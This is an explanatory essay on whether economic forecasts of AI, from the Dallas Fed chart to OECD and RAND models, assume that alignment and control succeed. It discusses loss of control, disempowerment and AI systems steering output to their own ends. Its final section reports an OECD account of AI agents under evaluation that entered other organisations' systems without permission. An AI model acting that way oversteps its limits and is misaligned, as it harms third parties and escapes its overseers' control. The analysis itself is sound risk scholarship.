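# How economic forecasts of AI assume that alignment and control succeed

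## What an economic forecast assumes, and how AI could fail

Economic forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how the technology will change output, productivity and employment over the coming years or decades. Central banks, budget offices, investment banks and academic economists all publish them. Every forecast depends on how capable AI becomes and how quickly firms adopt it. It also depends on whether AI systems keep doing what people want and stay under human control. Forecasters do not always state this last assumption, and whether they do affects how their forecasts should be interpreted.

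*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, June 2025) charts US output per person from 1870 to 2024, followed by four possible paths to 2050. One path continues the historical trend of about 1.9% growth a year. Another adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. The other two show a "singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence and changes the economy quickly and unpredictably. In the benign version, machines learn to produce everything, scarcity ends and output per person shoots upward. In the other, machines turn malevolent, humanity dies out and output per person drops to zero.

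Wynne and Derr give no probability for any of the four scenarios. They see "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either singularity, and they call the 0.3-point boost more reasonable. That boost is small. If it passes fully into output per person, ten years of growth at 2.2% instead of 1.9% would leave output per person about 3% above trend, where it would stay. Wynne and Derr put the difference in 2050 at "only a few thousand dollars" a head, and Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* puts it at roughly $2,900. The 0.3 points are the bottom of a range estimated by Goldman Sachs economists. The median of that range, 1.5 points, would by the same arithmetic lift output per person about 16% above trend.

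The chart circulated widely and annoyed some readers. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the political scientist Sean Richey objects that neither singularity line rests on a model, a regression or even a spreadsheet, and he prefers the plain trend line. This is a fair criticism of the shape of the curves, which Wynne and Derr themselves call hypothetical, but a weaker reason to remove them. Without the extinction line, a reader would see a smooth path to 2050 and no sign that it assumes AI stays safe.

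### What the figures measure

The *Glossary* of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles U.S. gross domestic product (GDP), defines GDP as the value of the final goods and services produced within the United States. GDP does not count lives or the existing stock of buildings and machines, so a disaster affects it only through the production that stops or the rebuilding that follows. A catastrophe that killed many people and spared the factories could raise GDP per person. After extinction, GDP per person would be undefined because the population would be zero, so the zero on the Dallas chart is a drawing convention.

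The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates total factor productivity (TFP) by dividing output by the combined inputs of labour and capital, so TFP rises when a firm makes more without adding workers or equipment. The labour force participation rate is the share of civilian adults living outside institutions who are "either working or actively looking for work", according to FRED's *Labor Force Participation Rate (CIVPART)*. A worker who loses a job to AI and stops looking for another leaves the labour force, which lowers the participation rate but may hardly change the unemployment rate.

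A baseline is the central path that an institution publishes, but institutions define "central" differently. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares projections for the US Congress, aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law (CBO, 2026). Ciccarelli, Darracq Pariès and colleagues (2025) at the European Central Bank (ECB) describe the baseline in *Exploring an uncertain future with the help of scenarios* as, in theory, the single most likely outcome. Neither is an average over everything that might happen. If economists raised their estimate of the chance of ruin from zero to 2%, the most likely path would not change.

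Ciccarelli and colleagues acknowledge that projections do not usually consider the probability of "Black Swan" events, which are very unlikely but would have a huge impact. Banks' stress tests do use such events, but they doubt that these scenarios would add much to monetary policy except in times of extreme uncertainty. So a central bank may leave an AI catastrophe out of its baseline for the same reason it leaves out other remote disasters, without having formed any view about AI.

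### Forecasts with conditions

A conditional forecast holds only if some assumed thing happens. An unconditional forecast averages over everything that might happen, including the outcomes nobody wants.

Central banks routinely make conditional forecasts. Inflation depends on interest rates, which the central bank sets, so its forecasters must first assume a path for rates. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) compares three options. The bank can assume that its rate stays constant, which is least realistic in a crisis. It can use the path that financial markets expect, as the Bank of England and the ECB do. Or its staff can let the model generate the path, which Coroneo counts as an unconditional forecast.

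Conditions of this sort do fail. In 2010–11 markets expected the Bank of England to tighten policy, so forecasts built on the market path assumed a tightening that did not happen. The failure was more serious for the ECB in 2022, when its central projections took oil and gas prices from futures markets and missed the surge in inflation that followed the outbreak of war in Ukraine. A separate war scenario, which ECB staff published that March, already had inflation at 7% for the year. For this reason, Coroneo warns that the scenarios a bank omits "may carry important implications for policymaking", and prefers that scenarios accompany a full probability distribution rather than replace it.

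In these cases the forecasters publish the condition, so a reader who disagrees with the market path for interest rates, or expects Congress to change the law, can see what to adjust.

Forecasts of AI can also state their conditions. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, an August 2026 commentary on what the Federal Reserve needs to know about AI, builds on a survey in which economists forecast output and employment under slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. It argues that no single forecast can represent a distribution that runs from a useful office assistant to a machine better than people at most of what they do. That distribution describes how capable AI might become, and the three levels of progress do not specify whether a highly capable system would be safe.

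A success-conditional forecast is one that holds only if AI stays aligned, under control and free of catastrophic misuse, whether or not that condition is stated.

### Three causes of failure and three sizes

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend. Control is people's ability to supervise, correct and switch off AI systems, aligned or not. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause serious harm. A system with badly mistaken aims may do little damage as long as its operators can still shut it down. A system that does exactly what its user asks may help that user with a biological weapon, so obedience to users does not protect against misuse.

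Failure here means a serious loss from any of these causes. It does not include AI that disappoints its investors, a possibility the Dallas chart omits, according to Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, cited in Moneywise. It also does not include AI that puts people out of work by doing their jobs well. Economists model both, and both can hurt an economy badly, but neither involves AI systems escaping control or serving an attacker.

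The size of a failure matters as much as its cause.

- A contained incident does limited damage. Criminals might use AI to break into a hospital group's computers and halt its operations for a week. People suffer, and the country's GDP for the year barely moves.
- A large recoverable catastrophe sets back a whole country or the world for years. An engineered pandemic is the usual example. The Covid-19 pandemic, which Coroneo lists among the shocks that forecasters could not have anticipated, gives some idea of the economic disruption, although a designed pathogen could be far deadlier.
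- A permanent loss is one from which there is no way back. The clearest example is extinction, which hundreds of researchers and company heads, in a 2023 statement that Moneywise reproduces, ranked with pandemics and nuclear war as a risk to reduce. Disempowerment, in which people survive but lose for good the ability to decide their own future, also belongs here.

The distinction between recoverable and permanent losses matters even for the simplest forecasting method, which is to extend the past trend. The 1.9% trend on the Dallas chart covers two world wars, the Great Depression and the Great Recession, so extending it roughly accounts for recoverable disasters at their historical frequency, though AI might change that frequency. The trend cannot account for a permanent loss, because an economy that had suffered one would not have survived to produce the data.

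### Putting failure into the sum

The effect of failure on a forecast follows from a short identity. Some notation:

- p is the failure probability: the chance that a failure of a stated size happens by a stated date.
- S is the outcome, such as GDP per person in 2050, if AI succeeds.
- F is the same outcome if AI fails.

Then

expected outcome = (1 − p) × S + p × F.

A value of p means little without the size of the failure and the date by which it would happen. A 10% chance of a contained incident this year is not comparable to a 10% chance of extinction by 2100. A forecaster who wants to cover all three sizes of failure needs a separate p and F for each, and the probability of success is one minus the sum of the three p values.

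If GDP per person in 2050 would be 100 on trend, the modest AI boost on the Dallas chart makes it 103, which is S. With an illustrative 2% chance of a catastrophe that leaves GDP per person at 50 that year, the expected outcome is 0.98 × 103 + 0.02 × 50, or 101.94. That risk removes a little over a third of the expected gain from AI, even though success is still 98% likely.

What of a forecaster who reports 103 and stops there? One reading is that the forecaster has set p to zero. The other is that 103 is a success-conditional forecast, correct for the worlds in which AI goes well and with no bearing on the rest. (There is a minor exception. If the failure is so small that F is nearly equal to S, the 103 survives more or less intact, which is why contained incidents seldom matter to a national forecast.)

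A catastrophe would prove the forecast with p at zero wrong, but it would leave the success-conditional forecast untested. Planners also need to treat the two readings differently. A finance ministry with its own estimate of p can use it to adjust a success-conditional figure for the risk of failure. If it makes the same adjustment to a figure that already averages over failure, it counts that risk twice.

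S is still hard to estimate. Published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%, and AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces that gap to disagreement over what AI can do, how much friction it meets and whether it can automate innovation. With estimates this far apart, a forecaster can easily focus only on S.

### Number, exclusion or silence

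Readers can judge a forecast by whether its authors include failure with a number, exclude it in words, or never mention it. To include it with a number, they must give both a probability and a loss, which a reader can put into the identity above. Wynne and Derr draw the loss from extinction but give no probability. Their preferred line, the modest boost, is best read as an exclusion in words, because they name the catastrophe and say why they set it aside.

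A more explicit case comes from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate that by 2030 US GDP would be 1.6% higher than without AI under modest change, 8.3% higher under substantial change and 32% higher under extreme change. They attach no probabilities to these scenarios and say they are not predictions. In their caveats, they list "catastrophic risks" among the forces the framework omits, along with business cycles and financial disruption, and add that any of these could be important in any of the scenarios. The 32% figure therefore describes a world without a catastrophe, and they don't estimate how likely such a world is.

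A forecast that leaves out AI failure without saying so is harder to interpret. *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), a speech by a governor of the Federal Reserve, offers three scenarios: AI spreads gradually and workers adapt, it advances so fast that it produces a "jobless boom", or progress stalls and investment collapses. None of them mentions losing control of an AI system or using one for an attack. But Barr introduces them by remarking that predictions run "from the utopian to the apocalyptic", and the footnote to that remark cites Wynne and Derr. Barr had evidently come across the extinction line and built three scenarios without it. Leaving failure out of a forecast is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster thinks it impossible. Failure may lie outside the speaker's job, or there may be no data from which to model it.

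It is also hard to establish that someone did not mention failure. On 16 November 2026 Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, described work by Fed staff on possible effects of AI. EconoTimes' *Fed Outlines Three Super Intelligence Scenarios for U.S. Jobs and Growth* (2026) lists three illustrative paths, which are widely shared gains, growth with displaced workers, and heavy investment that disappoints. The Associated Press account, Rugaber's *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026), gives the risks as job losses and a fall in share prices. Pringle's *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (2026) reports that the contingencies also cover bad actors attacking critical infrastructure, which is misuse. Someone who read only the first two reports would conclude that failure never came up.

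## Productivity and growth models

Some models of AI and output add up the savings from tasks that get a little cheaper. In others, machines do all the work and build more machines. In general, the larger the predicted gain, the more of it is income for whoever controls the machines, so the forecast depends more on people keeping that control.

### Savings added up task by task

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result on how a saving in one part of an economy affects the whole. If a task accounts for 1% of output and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by about 0.1%. Over all the tasks that AI affects,

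TFP gain = share of output from affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could do or assist with about 20% of the work in the US economy. A study of computer vision had found that firms could profitably automate only about 23% of the work technically within reach. Acemoglu applies that proportion to AI in general, which leaves 4.6% of output. For the saving, Acemoglu averages two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support, and gets 27% of labour cost. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so total cost falls by about 15%. Then

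0.046 × 0.15 = 0.0069,

or about 0.7% more TFP after ten years. (AI Frontiers gives the figure as 0.71%.) Acemoglu suspects that even this is too high, because both experiments used tasks with a clear measure of success. AI may save less on work such as diagnosing a patient's cough, where the right answer depends on context and may take weeks to emerge. Allowing for such tasks brings the gain down to a little over 0.5%.

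Other forecasters assume similar savings per task but get larger results, mainly because they expect AI to reach more of the economy. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from a labour cost saving of 25% and counts about 40% of US output as exposed to AI. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, use a productivity gain of around 30%, and in their faster scenario, adoption reaches 40% within a decade. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that AI could automate about a quarter of US work tasks, more than five times Acemoglu's 4.6%.

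Goldman Sachs projects that AI will add 1.5 percentage points to productivity growth every year for ten years, whereas Penn Wharton projects a total GDP gain of 1.5% by 2035. According to AI Frontiers, the OECD's models project barely more than half a percentage point a year, because their builders expect licensing, liability and regulation to slow adoption.

These numbers probably already include some failure. When a customer-support agent has to correct a wrong answer from an AI assistant, the time spent reduces the measured saving, so the 27% reflects everyday unreliability. But a failure that happens once in ten thousand deployments, or once in a generation, will almost never appear in a trial lasting a few months. An economist who scales up trial results therefore includes the small failures in the forecast and omits the large ones, perhaps without having decided to.

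AI may create what Acemoglu calls "bad tasks", new lines of business that earn revenue by making people worse off, such as by manipulating them online. Using studies of social media, he estimates that bad tasks could raise GDP by about 2% while lowering welfare by about 0.72%, a net welfare loss of about 36 cents per dollar of revenue. GDP rises because it counts what customers and advertisers pay for the service but not the harm to users, which has no market price.

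*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu gives no reason to expect AI's harms to resemble those of social media, or to expect new bad tasks to outweigh new good ones. It also points out that the final productivity estimate includes neither. Both objections seem right, and they make 0.72% more an illustration than a forecast. It is still useful because it separates output from welfare within an ordinary productivity model, but it is little help in understanding failure. Bad tasks are a steady, profitable nuisance that regulators could tax or ban. To include an engineered pandemic, a forecaster would need to estimate its probability and the resulting loss of life and output, neither of which can be derived from a firm's revenue.

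### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues start from the same multiplication and add capital, wages and unemployment. They break every task into instances. Reviewing one contract, for example, is an instance of the task of reviewing contracts. AI can handle some instances while people handle others. AI either augments a worker, who gets more done, or automates the instance.

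Five inputs describe AI in each scenario: how many tasks it can affect, how much of that work people actually use it for, the productivity gain where they use it, the proportion it automates, and how many new tasks for people appear as old ones go. The first three determine productivity:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × tasks affected × use × gain.

In the substantial scenario, this comes to 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. (The 0.45 is a logarithm, equivalent to a 57% gain on each instance.) The table gives the main inputs and results for 2030.

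| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where used | 35% | 57% | over 100% |
| Share of AI work fully automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
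| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

GDP rises by much more than TFP because investors add capital. Automated work needs computers and data centres, and in the substantial scenario the capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would have been without AI. The size of this response is uncertain. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 21% above the no-AI path if investors require higher returns to supply more capital, and 43% above it if they supply any amount at an unchanged return.

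Unemployment comes from two frictions: wages adjust slowly, and workers have difficulty changing occupations. AI reduces the demand for cognitive workers, including managers, professionals, sales staff and office staff. Firms would keep them all only if their pay fell to a lower level, but pay closes only half the gap each year, so firms lay people off. Those workers then look for jobs elsewhere, but moving to a different field, such as from software engineering to electrical work, takes time. In normal times, Korinek and colleagues count an hour of searching outside one's old field as worth 17% of an hour inside it. They lower that to 4% in the extreme scenario, arguing that changing fields gets harder when a large part of a profession tries it at once.

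The unemployment forecast depends heavily on how quickly wages adjust. If cognitive workers' pay adjusted immediately, their unemployment rate in the extreme scenario would be 2.6% instead of 17.9%, but their wages would be 42% below the no-AI path.

Total labour income in the extreme scenario is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because labour's share falls by a quarter while output rises by a third. The whole gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and leave everyone else much better off. That calculation assumes that human owners receive the income and that a government is able to tax them.

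The economists gave no probabilities for their three scenarios, but they also surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose median answers imply GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The questions covered what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long a displaced worker will need to find a new occupation. None covered accidents, attacks or loss of control. The public's 8.6%, like the economists' 8.3%, therefore depends on alignment and control succeeding, even if many respondents worry about catastrophe.

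The abstract does not mention catastrophic risks, and the caveat about them appears a few pages later, in the introduction. But Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reported that the paper excludes these risks, and added that three Anthropic researchers had just warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. So the exclusion can hardly reflect a view inside the company that the risk is negligible.

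Korinek and colleagues rightly apply the caveat about catastrophe to all three scenarios, because a catastrophe does not require widespread use of AI. A single group can misuse a capable system while most firms are still running pilot projects. Slow adoption keeps GDP near the modest path but does little to keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it.

The model can represent a contained incident without changes. If a series of AI failures at banks and hospitals led employers to use AI for 20% of eligible work in 2030 instead of 40%, the TFP gain in the substantial scenario would halve, from 3.2% to 1.6% by the formula above. A large catastrophe would require new equations, because the model's labour force follows a fixed path and its capital is lost only through ordinary wear.

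### When machines can do all the work

Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because they leave out robots. Other economists ask what would happen if AI and robots could do everything people are paid for. In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek says that land was the bottleneck in farming societies and that labour has been the bottleneck since industrialisation, because people can build more machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. AI would make labour reproducible, like machines.

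The arithmetic is short. A technical note from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gives it for the case where machines need no human help and nothing else runs out. Let q be the yearly output from one unit of machine capital, s the share of output that goes into new machines, and δ the share of machines that wear out each year. Then

growth rate = s × q − δ.

If producing a dollar of output a year takes two dollars of machines, then q, the yearly output per dollar of machines, is 0.5. With 40% of output invested and 5% of machines wearing out each year, the economy grows at 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 15% a year. The number of people does not appear in the formula, although it matters today because adding machines to a fixed workforce brings diminishing returns.

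Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity, and automation moves from simpler tasks to more complex ones. Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. They can keep rising indefinitely if there are always harder tasks that only people can do, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and automation reaches it. Growth in the fastest scenarios reaches 18% a year, according to AI Frontiers.

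*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023; new version in the *Annual Review of Economics*, 2026) reviews the wider literature. It finds that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically and lower labour's share of income. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. Wages could rise or fall, since they equal output multiplied by labour's share, and output would grow explosively while that share fell sharply. Central Banking's *AI could trigger explosive growth* reports the limiting case, in which labour's share falls to zero.

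The research channel works through a feedback loop, which Korinek and colleagues' model helps to explain even though they cut the loop themselves. In their model,

growth rate of ideas = c × R ÷ A^2.86,

where R is spending on research, A is the existing stock of ideas and c is a constant. The exponent, which they base on historical data, captures the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. For A to grow steadily, R has to grow 2.86 times as fast. Without AI, research spending in the model rises about 4.8% a year and ideas grow at 1.67%. If AI researchers multiplied so quickly that effective research rose 30% a year, ideas would eventually grow at about 10%.

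Growth can be very fast but steady. For it to be explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, new ideas must make AI researchers cheaper or better, so that research (R) accelerates as the stock of ideas (A) grows. Korinek and colleagues leave out this effect because they set AI's abilities in advance for each scenario. Research in their model speeds up only because a richer economy spends more on it, and by 2030 the stock of ideas is just 0.6% above the no-AI path even in the extreme scenario. They call this a likely lower bound and say that their model cannot generate the explosive acceleration that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) study.

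Those four economists examine when automating AI research would produce explosive growth. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) describes the conditions they identify as demanding. The risk that alignment or control fails would enter such a model at the point where growth takes off, because in the same feedback loop that raises output, existing AI systems design new ones. That risk would plausibly depend on how much of the research people still understood and checked, so a fixed yearly chance of disaster would probably misrepresent it.

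*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, joins a model of AI development driven by computing power to a model of automation and a model of growth with investment. Anyone can run it online with their own assumptions. Epoch AI calls it an integrated assessment model. In climate economics, such models usually include a damage function, which converts warming into lost output. None of the three components that Epoch AI lists does this for harm from AI. Users can explore many speeds of automation, but modelling a path on which AI does large-scale damage would require a fourth component.

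In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI could raise world growth about tenfold. They consider nine counterarguments, including alignment issues, regulation and production bottlenecks. They judge most of the nine unlikely to be decisive, and conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

That list includes alignment as a possible brake on growth, because firms may hold back systems they cannot trust, just as they hold back systems they cannot power. This delay is a real effect of misalignment and the easiest to include in a growth model, but it occurs only if people notice the problem and slow down. If they deployed misaligned systems anyway and output soared, the forecast of explosive growth would be correct, but people might be in serious trouble.

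Most of the dispute over these models concerns bottlenecks. Health care and education may resist automation and take up a growing share of spending. Power may also run short, since one estimate puts demand from AI data centres at 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level. Arguments like these lower the forecast outcome if AI succeeds. A forecaster who cuts a growth forecast from 18% to 4% because of power shortages has changed S, in the notation of the previous section, without addressing p or F.

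### Tools or agents

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research institute RAND, comes closest to stating the price of caution. Sytsma compares two futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people work. In Agent World, AI systems work on their own, replace people completely where that pays, and can multiply. Output in Agent World is

Y = K^0.35 × [A × (H + ωN)]^0.65,

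where K is physical capital, A is technology, H is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents and ω is how many people's work one agent can do. Sytsma lets ω range from 1 to 10. In Tool World the term ωN disappears. Agents also join the research workforce, so they raise A as well.

Most of the inputs are unknown, so Sytsma draws them at random from wide ranges and runs the model 1,000 times. Growth averages 5.8% a year in Agent World, 2.0% in Tool World and 1.8% with no AI. By 2045 the Agent World economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World economy. A few extreme runs pull these averages up, and Agent World's median growth advantage over Tool World is 2.6 percentage points, compared with a mean of 3.8. Tool World comes out slightly ahead in about 2% of runs, because agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce. The result depends most on how many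 agents a given amount of computing power can run, which Sytsma varies by a factor of 1,000.

Sytsma explicitly excludes the possibility of failure on the report's opening page, in the summary, and in the section on the model, which assumes that AI systems operate "without causing harm or pursuing goals that are misaligned with human welfare". The section on limitations repeats that the model has "no notion of AI misbehavior or catastrophe". Sytsma's reason is that policymakers who want to weigh the benefits of autonomous AI against its dangers need an estimate of the benefits, and the report gives an upper bound on them.

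Sytsma then asks how much Tool World's safety would have to be worth to make up for the lost growth. Through 2045, it would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP, depending on the planner's attitude to risk. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the range is 2.4 to 7.7 times. Sytsma calls the first range a fairly low bar, given what avoiding extinction would be worth. The calculation doesn't include a probability of disaster, so readers have to supply that probability, p, to judge which world is better.

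Two features complicate the comparison. First, it gives the safety benefit to Tool World, although restricting AI to tools reduces the danger of losing control but may do little about misuse. Second, growth is highest in runs where agents make up more than 90% of the research workforce. In those runs, the advantage over Tool World reaches at least 25 percentage points by 2045, while partial integration brings only small improvements. Because people would do less than a tenth of the research, the assumption of continued safety is hardest to justify in the runs where it contributes most to the average.

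### Who receives the output

All these models treat AI as a kind of capital or hired labour that works for somebody. Its output belongs to its owners, who spend it, invest it or pay tax on it. Economists make the same assumption about tractors, where it is safe enough to leave unstated.

The assumption matters because output and human consumption are different quantities. Korinek and colleagues divide output in the usual way:

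output = consumption + investment + research.

Suppose GDP doubles from 100 to 200 while investment and research together rise from 25 to 160. Consumption then falls from 75 to 40. The GDP figures would be the same whether people chose this to save for a richer future or AI systems chose it to gain computing power for their own ends, because a new data centre counts as investment even if no one ever benefits from it.

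Under the growth formula for a fully automated economy, with q at 0.5 and wear at 5%, an economy that reinvests 40% of its output grows at 15% a year, and one that reinvests 90% grows at 40%. The faster-growing economy leaves at most a tenth of its output for people. If output is enormous, that tenth could still make everyone rich, provided that whoever or whatever runs the machines keeps handing it over, which the growth rate does not guarantee.

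Sytsma concedes in a footnote that counting the work of AI agents as a gain for people "may be problematic" if the agents' interests diverge from human welfare, or if the returns go mainly to AI systems. Sytsma keeps the assumption to treat growth and alignment as separate questions, and adds that the case for Tool World gets stronger if agents cannot be reliably aligned. This separation is reasonable, but it means that Agent World's GDP measures a benefit to people only if alignment succeeds.

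Ruan uses welfare economics to argue that after AGI, output may no longer track human flourishing, even when AI systems do nothing wrong. An economy can produce more goods while people lose agency, health or trust in each other. Ruan also cites Perrier, who points out that AI systems may act as tools, delegates, strategic players or manipulators of people's choices, and that market outcomes mean something different in each case. Growth models generally treat AI only as a tool or a delegate. A manipulative system could satisfy wants that it had created, and the sales would count towards GDP, much as Acemoglu's bad tasks do.

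Most people live mainly on wages. In the modest scenario, labour still receives 59.4% of income, so people would keep earning most of what they earn now even if the returns on AI never reached them. As labour's share falls, households depend more on dividends, rents and public transfers, which require that human owners and governments can still direct the machines or collect what they produce. A falling labour share is a problem of distribution and not in itself a failure, but it removes the income that would have cushioned people if control were lost.

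This also affects the identity in the previous section, where F was the outcome after a failure. For an engineered pandemic, GDP is a tolerable measure of F, although it doesn't count the deaths. For disempowerment, GDP can be badly misleading, because measured output might be higher than S under AI systems that humans no longer control. Adding failure to a GDP forecast could then raise the expected figure. A forecaster who wants to include permanent losses should use human consumption or a broader measure of welfare.

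Economic modelers have little quantitative research on existential risk from AI to draw on. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI and well-being and classed 86% of those on existential risk as purely conceptual.

The table below shows whether each forecast puts a number on alignment or control failure, states that it excludes failure, or does not mention it. An abstract alone cannot show that a paper never mentions failure, since Korinek and colleagues address it in their paper but not in their abstract. A failure term would enter the Goldman Sachs, OECD and Penn Wharton estimates in the same place as in Acemoglu's.

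| Model | Treatment of failure | Where a failure term would enter |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | A number for harmful everyday uses, none for failure | As a separate expected loss, subtracted from the gain on tasks |
| Korinek and colleagues | Stated exclusion | Lower use of AI after an incident; fewer workers and less capital after a catastrophe |
| Korinek and Suh | Not mentioned in the abstract | The share of capital's output that people can claim |
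| Trammell and Korinek | Not mentioned in the abstract | The same share, which matters more as labour's income falls |
| GATE | Not mentioned in the abstract | A damage function, as in climate models |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Alignment named as a possible brake on growth | The speed of deployment, and separately who benefits from the output |
| Sytsma | Stated exclusion | The agents' contribution, ωN, counted only so far as it serves people |

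## Official forecasts and the AI risks they model

Official forecasters look only a few years ahead, and over that period AI affects output mainly through company spending on building it. A data centre adds to GDP during construction, whatever the systems inside it do later. Near-term official forecasts therefore depend less on alignment and control than the growth models do. The assumption that they succeed matters more when the same forecasters estimate how much AI will add to productivity.

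### AI in the OECD's forecast

On 4 December 2026 the OECD raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 from 2.9% to 3.2%, and it expects 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028. According to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), the OECD attributes part of this strength to the boom in AI investment and the accompanying production and trade in AI-related goods.

The OECD says that AI could raise growth above its current forecast if people use AI more widely and more intensively. It estimates that this could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would raise productivity by about 2% to 6% over ten years. Fewer than 10% of individuals use AI every day, and most firms that have adopted it have yet to reorganise their work around it.

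The condition concerns adoption, but meeting it depends indirectly on safety, because firms that had to pull AI out of their systems after a serious attack would not reach the level of use the range depends on. The range is therefore a success-conditional forecast, whereas the 3.3% would hold despite a good deal of bad behaviour by AI systems, as long as construction continued.

The OECD also keeps its worst scenario outside the baseline. *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (Feng Difan 冯迪凡, 2026) reports that the OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, made this clear when he presented the report. The 3.3% is therefore a central path, and a reader who wants an average has to add the bad outcomes. If, for illustration, a scenario with 2.6% growth in 2027 had a one-in-five chance and all other outcomes averaged 3.3%, the overall average would be 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 3.3, or 3.16%.

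### A fall in share prices

In the OECD's downside scenario, global growth would be 2.6% in 2027. Energy prices stay high, share prices fall around the world and investors demand more compensation for risk. Together these reduce global growth by about 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and, as The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026) reports, by 0.6 points in 2028. The headline of Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’* (2026) reflects Scarpetta's description of the scenario.

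Feng draws on the OECD's report to describe several ways a market correction could spread. A few large technology companies do most of the investing, and they increasingly borrow to do it. If their earnings disappoint, their valuations fall and new finance costs more. They then delay or drop planned data centres, which leaves less computing power for developing and running AI in later years.

Better hardware can also hurt the owners of old hardware. The computing power a dollar buys in leading AI chips has grown by 49% a year. At that rate it more than triples in three years, so a data centre can become uncompetitive before its owner has recovered the cost. If the owner has pledged the equipment as collateral, its falling value also makes borrowing harder.

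The OECD's figure of 0.7 points combines this with expensive energy, so it does not show how much damage AI would do alone. Ana Galvao, an analyst at Bloomberg, described to Feng a simulation that comes closer to showing this. In it, US shares fall by 20%, uncertainty jumps, companies pay more to borrow and investment in data centres pauses. World GDP is 1.3% lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion, and US growth nearly stops. The loss might be larger if banks could no longer operate normally.

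The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also warned in October 2026 that the global economy could suffer if AI companies do not earn the profits they have promised, as Hale (2026) reports in *Lack of promised profit could tank the global economy*.

In all these cases investors earn less from AI than they expected, which can happen even if AI systems are perfectly aligned. The simulations lower S but don't estimate F. A finance ministry that has planned for a fall in technology shares may still have done nothing about other AI risks.

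### The box on AI safety incidents

The OECD's December report also contains a box on AI safety incidents. It starts from events earlier in 2026, when AI agents under evaluation had internet access and entered other organisations' systems without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as running programs or logging in to accounts. The evaluations took place at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

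The OECD concludes from these events that AI can do real harm even while its developers are still testing it. It also notes that these agents pursued their goals in ways their developers had not foreseen, which it treats as a different danger from software malfunction, poor setup by operators or misuse by criminals. The OECD is describing misalignment here, in a publication that mainly forecasts GDP.

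The OECD says agents could make the danger worse because they work with real credentials, tools and connections to other systems, and because people find their behaviour hard to predict and monitor. AI also helps defenders, but it may shorten the time they have to notice, contain and respond to a threat. As banks, digital services and critical infrastructure come to rely on AI, an incident at one organisation could spread to others that use the same technology, service provider or supply chain.

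The OECD then estimates losses for the United States. Its scenarios run from the failure of an AI system built into commercial software to an AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure. A single severe event would cost between $11 billion and $85 billion, depending on the scenario.

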